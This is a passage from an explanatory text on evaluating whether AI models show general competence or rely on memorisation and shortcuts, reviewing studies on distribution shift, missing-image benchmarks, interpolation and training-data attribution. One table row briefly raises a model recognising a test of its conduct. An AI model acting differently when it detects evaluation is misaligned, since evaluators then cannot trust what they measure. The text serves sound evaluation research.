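Each out-of-distribution test sets general competence against one rival explanation. In the table, a pass is evidence against the rival in the second column, and a failure is evidence for it. The last two columns list what else could produce each result. (In a retraining experiment, a pass means that the score holds up after the researchers remove the data.)

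| Shift | Rival it tests | What else could explain a pass | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Recall of the old questions | Patterns that run through the whole benchmark | Harder questions or inconsistent answers |
| Changed rules | A procedure tied to the usual rule | Practice with the changed rule | A misread rule, or an added demand such as counting |
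| Material newer than the model | Recall of the answer | Older problems with the same solution, or an answer found online | Harder problems or unfamiliar software |
| Strange image styles or distortions | Exposure to that style | Similar images in the training data after all | Too little information left in the image |
| Retraining without suspect data | Dependence on that data | Examples that the filter missed | Useful material that the filter removed by mistake |
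| New combinations in an invented world | Habits tied to the practised combinations | An equivalent combination in training | Too few combinations to learn the rule from |
| New situations in a test of conduct | A habit learned from similar cases | The model recognises the test | A stronger temptation |

### How far one result should change an opinion

Suppose a tester thinks that general competence and one rival are equally likely to explain a high score, and that one of them must be right. A competent model would pass the shifted test 90% of the time, and a model that relies on the rival would pass 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the probability of competence after a pass:

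(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the rival would pass 80% of the time, the same pass raises the probability only to 53%.

| Chance of passing if competent | Chance of passing with the rival | Probability of competence after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

In the last row, the shift has also made the questions harder. A pass is as informative as in the first row, because a competent model is still three times as likely to pass, but competent models now fail often too, which makes a failure much less informative.

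A second pass would raise the probability from 75% to 90% if the two results were independent. But if a rival explanation accounts for the first pass, the model would probably pass another test of the same kind, so repeating the same shift adds little evidence. A different shift adds more, because the model would probably fail it if one of the remaining rival explanations were true.

These percentages are judgements, but testers can measure some of them. They can test human solvers or a reference model to see how often a competent solver passes. They can also build a model that can rely only on what the rival explanation describes, and see how often it passes.

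### When the right answer is an unlikely one

Even when a task has only one right answer, a language model is more likely to get it right if the answer is ordinary text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. In one experiment, the models had to decode three sets of sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The first set came from a news site, the second had some words replaced with unlikely ones, and the third also had its word order shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

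McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence, so it wouldn't matter how common the right one was. When the learning is imperfect, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor is highest for the most ordinary one. For example, when a sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

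Rare tasks were also harder than common ones. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 1/150 as often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself. The effect also remained when the common and rare tasks had identical answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and 0% on a similar formula with no special use.

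A distribution shift can lower a score just by making the right answers less common. A test can also overstate a model's ability if all the answers are predictable. In a decoding task, for example, the model can correct its mistakes by guessing a sensible sentence. Testers should match how common the answers are in the original and shifted versions, and include some unlikely ones in both. McCoy and colleagues claim only that uncommon answers and tasks are harder for these models, not impossible. They mostly used plain prompts, without step-by-step reasoning.

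The following year they tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least. The effect of task rarity seemed at first to have mostly disappeared. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But when every word in a sorting task began with the same letter, it was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

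The model also used more tokens of hidden reasoning on uncommon answers, and on some rare tasks even where its accuracy was the same. Token counts can therefore reveal a difference when both scores are close to 100%. They are weaker evidence than accuracy, because a careful solver who decodes a message and gets nonsense has good reason to check the work.

Explicit instructions can make rare ciphers easier for models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model works out instructions for a task. The method helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to wrap from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at low effort, but GPT-4o got worse. Some failures on rare ciphers therefore occurred because the model didn't apply a procedure it could follow when prompted.

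A tester can measure a preference directly by removing all evidence for any answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gives models a cipher puzzle made of random letters, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible. If a model keeps choosing 13, the preference must come from the model.

### Questions about missing images

A new question can also give away its answer through patterns it shares with old questions. Most shifts remove what a rival explanation depends on, but in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images that the ability itself depends on. They gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images from six benchmarks without mentioning that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. In a separate test, models often described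 the missing images in confident detail.

The percentage of its score that a model keeps without images doesn't account for random guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing from both scores lowers that to 57%. Asadi and colleagues also report that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their own figures for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA contradict this, since it scored 32% without images and 69% with them. Even so, the models were clearly getting many answers from the text.

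The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. They removed the images, so the model could rely only on the text. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before the fine-tuning.

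A good score on new ReXVQA questions is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, because a model relying only on cues in the text would also be very likely to score well. The text-only model's result doesn't show that the leading models used the same cues. That model was also trained on the benchmark's training questions, which the radiologists hadn't practised on.

To find questions that can be answered without the image, testers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction than when the image was left out without comment, so the usual check may miss some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present. But the instruction may simply have made it more cautious, and they acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism.

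They also propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, with images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance.

The cleaning accounts for part of that fall. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions, so the procedure discards many questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps the questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer. The cleaned benchmark is useful for comparing those three models, as the researchers intend, but it underestimates how well each one uses images.

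### Inside or outside the training data

A model may also answer a new question by combining similar training examples. People often call this interpolation and contrast it with extrapolation beyond the training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that this distinction is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

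An image can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. For three points on a sheet of paper, it is the triangle they form. Under this definition, handling a new image counts as interpolation if its point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

A point lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than for any training example. With thousands of coordinates, there are so many possible sums that nearly every new point is extreme on at least one. For N examples spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if N is less than about

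2^(d/2) ÷ d

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion examples. Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. When they used 10 of the features that a trained network computes from small photographs, 92% of the test images fell inside the hull, but with 30 features almost none did.

Those test images came from the same collection as the training images. If "out-of-distribution" meant "outside the hull", ordinary test questions would qualify too. This is another reason for testers to say how their inputs are new. Nearly every model extrapolates outside the hull, so doing so is not a sign of general competence.

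Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network's features contain much less independent information than their number suggests. In small networks that classified digits and photographs, 128 features could be compressed to 8 or even 4 numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. After this compression, most test images fell inside the hull of the training examples. An image's distance from the nearest training example also predicted mistakes better than whether the image was inside the hull.

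This supports treating novelty as a matter of degree, at least for small image classifiers. But Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance using the network's own features. A network that has learned what makes an image a 7 will place new 7s close to the 7s it was trained on, so closeness may result from skill rather than being an alternative explanation for the network's performance.

Tests of behaviour can't always separate training-data effects from general competence. Suppose one model adds numbers by carrying digits, while another blends thousands of stored sums well enough to correctly answer every sum anyone tries. A tester can look for a sum on which they differ, perhaps one with hundreds of digits, but if both get it right, the tester still can't tell which model uses which method. General competence doesn't depend on the method, so the second model has it too, at least over the range that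 testers have checked.

People may also rely on patterns. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the scores that 42 open models gave to possible answers helped predict which everyday reasoning questions people got right. This result barely changed after controlling for how common the word sequences were. The overlap could arise because people and models use similar mechanisms, or because some questions are harder for any solver.

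### If training covers every common task

Whether a model has general competence or has only been trained on well-chosen examples matters little if developers can train it on every task it will face. This is largely the case for a product with a narrow purpose, whose developer can check that requests stay within that purpose.

This argument is less convincing for longer tasks, because a common task often contains an uncommon step. If each step has a 95% chance of being familiar, independently of the others, a task with 20 steps has a 64% chance of including at least one unfamiliar step. New software and laws also keep creating tasks that earlier training data could not cover.

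Users may not notice when a task exceeds a model's competence. When GPT-4 failed to decode a rare cipher, it sometimes gave a famous quotation instead of the message. A reader who couldn't decode the cipher could not have spotted the mistake. Because models tend to replace unusual answers with ordinary ones, their errors can look most plausible when the unusual detail matters.

### Evidence from inside the model

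Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared questions that need reasoning with questions that need recall, and calculated

r = average activations for reasoning questions − average activations for recall questions

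The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Questions that GPT-4o had rated as needing more reasoning generally lay further along it. The researchers also added a multiple of r to Gemma2-9B's activations, which raised its accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but on GSM8K only from 61.9% to 63.5%.

Pushing the models the other way lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. Another possible explanation is that the push does more harm on harder questions, and GSM-Symbolic's questions are often harder because they have larger numbers.

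The direction may partly reflect the kind of question the model received rather than how the model answers it. If so, it might label a leaked arithmetic problem as reasoning even when the model recalls the answer. The same direction did separate reasoning from recall across several subjects and at least two languages, so it doesn't just represent one topic. But the researchers studied only small models and mostly short answers, and such findings may not carry over to other models. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), classifiers that used activations to predict when a model would be sensitive to physics shortcuts worked less well on other models.

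Recall and reasoning can also occur together. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. One example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Early in training, the models gave the right first digit even for the examples with wrong answers. Later they memorised the wrong answers, but still added new numbers correctly.

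The correct result was still present in the model. When the researchers read out its prediction of the first digit at the second-to-last layer, the prediction was right for about half of the memorised examples and matched the memorised wrong answer for only about 10%. By the last layer, the model almost always gave the memorised digit.

In a second task, models answered questions such as who a person's mentor had a crush on, which requires identifying the mentor first. Removing information about this middle person from the activations made the models worse at recalling memorised wrong answers. Recall shouldn't need that information, so memorisation was relying on the steps used for reasoning.

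A model may therefore be able to solve a problem even when it gives a memorised answer, and signs of reasoning inside it don't prove that reasoning determined the answer. Du and colleagues trained these models from scratch, and the models didn't write out their steps, so the mechanism may differ in large reasoning models.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to ask which training documents made an answer more likely. Removing each document and training again would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

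influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a document, L is the model's loss on that document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇ measures how a small change in each parameter would affect L or f. H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive result means that giving the document slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

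Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematics question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

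Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematics question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from such documents and were not retrieving answers. If so, developers may not need to cover every case in the training data, which is another reply to the objection about common tasks.

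The evidence applies only to easy mathematics that the models could already do well, and the procedures carried over only between questions of the same type. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so the rest could have contained an influential copy of an answer.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that influence scores can miss groups of documents that teach the same thing, because removing any one of them changes little. Repetition alone doesn't easily explain the contrast between facts and mathematics, though, because the height of Mount Everest and an answer such as 21 both appear in countless documents. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may also score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest. For example, a page about slopes might score highly because of its step-by-step layout, not its formula.

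Researchers need cases where they know the source to measure these errors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. It finds that repeated information and distracting documents make tracing less accurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

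The most direct check is to remove the documents that seem influential and train again. Ruis and colleagues did this with fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports a similar check on pretraining data, which required 270 models, each with only 67 million parameters. For a large model, tracing can suggest which documents to remove, but few researchers could afford the retraining needed to see whether removing them changes the answer.
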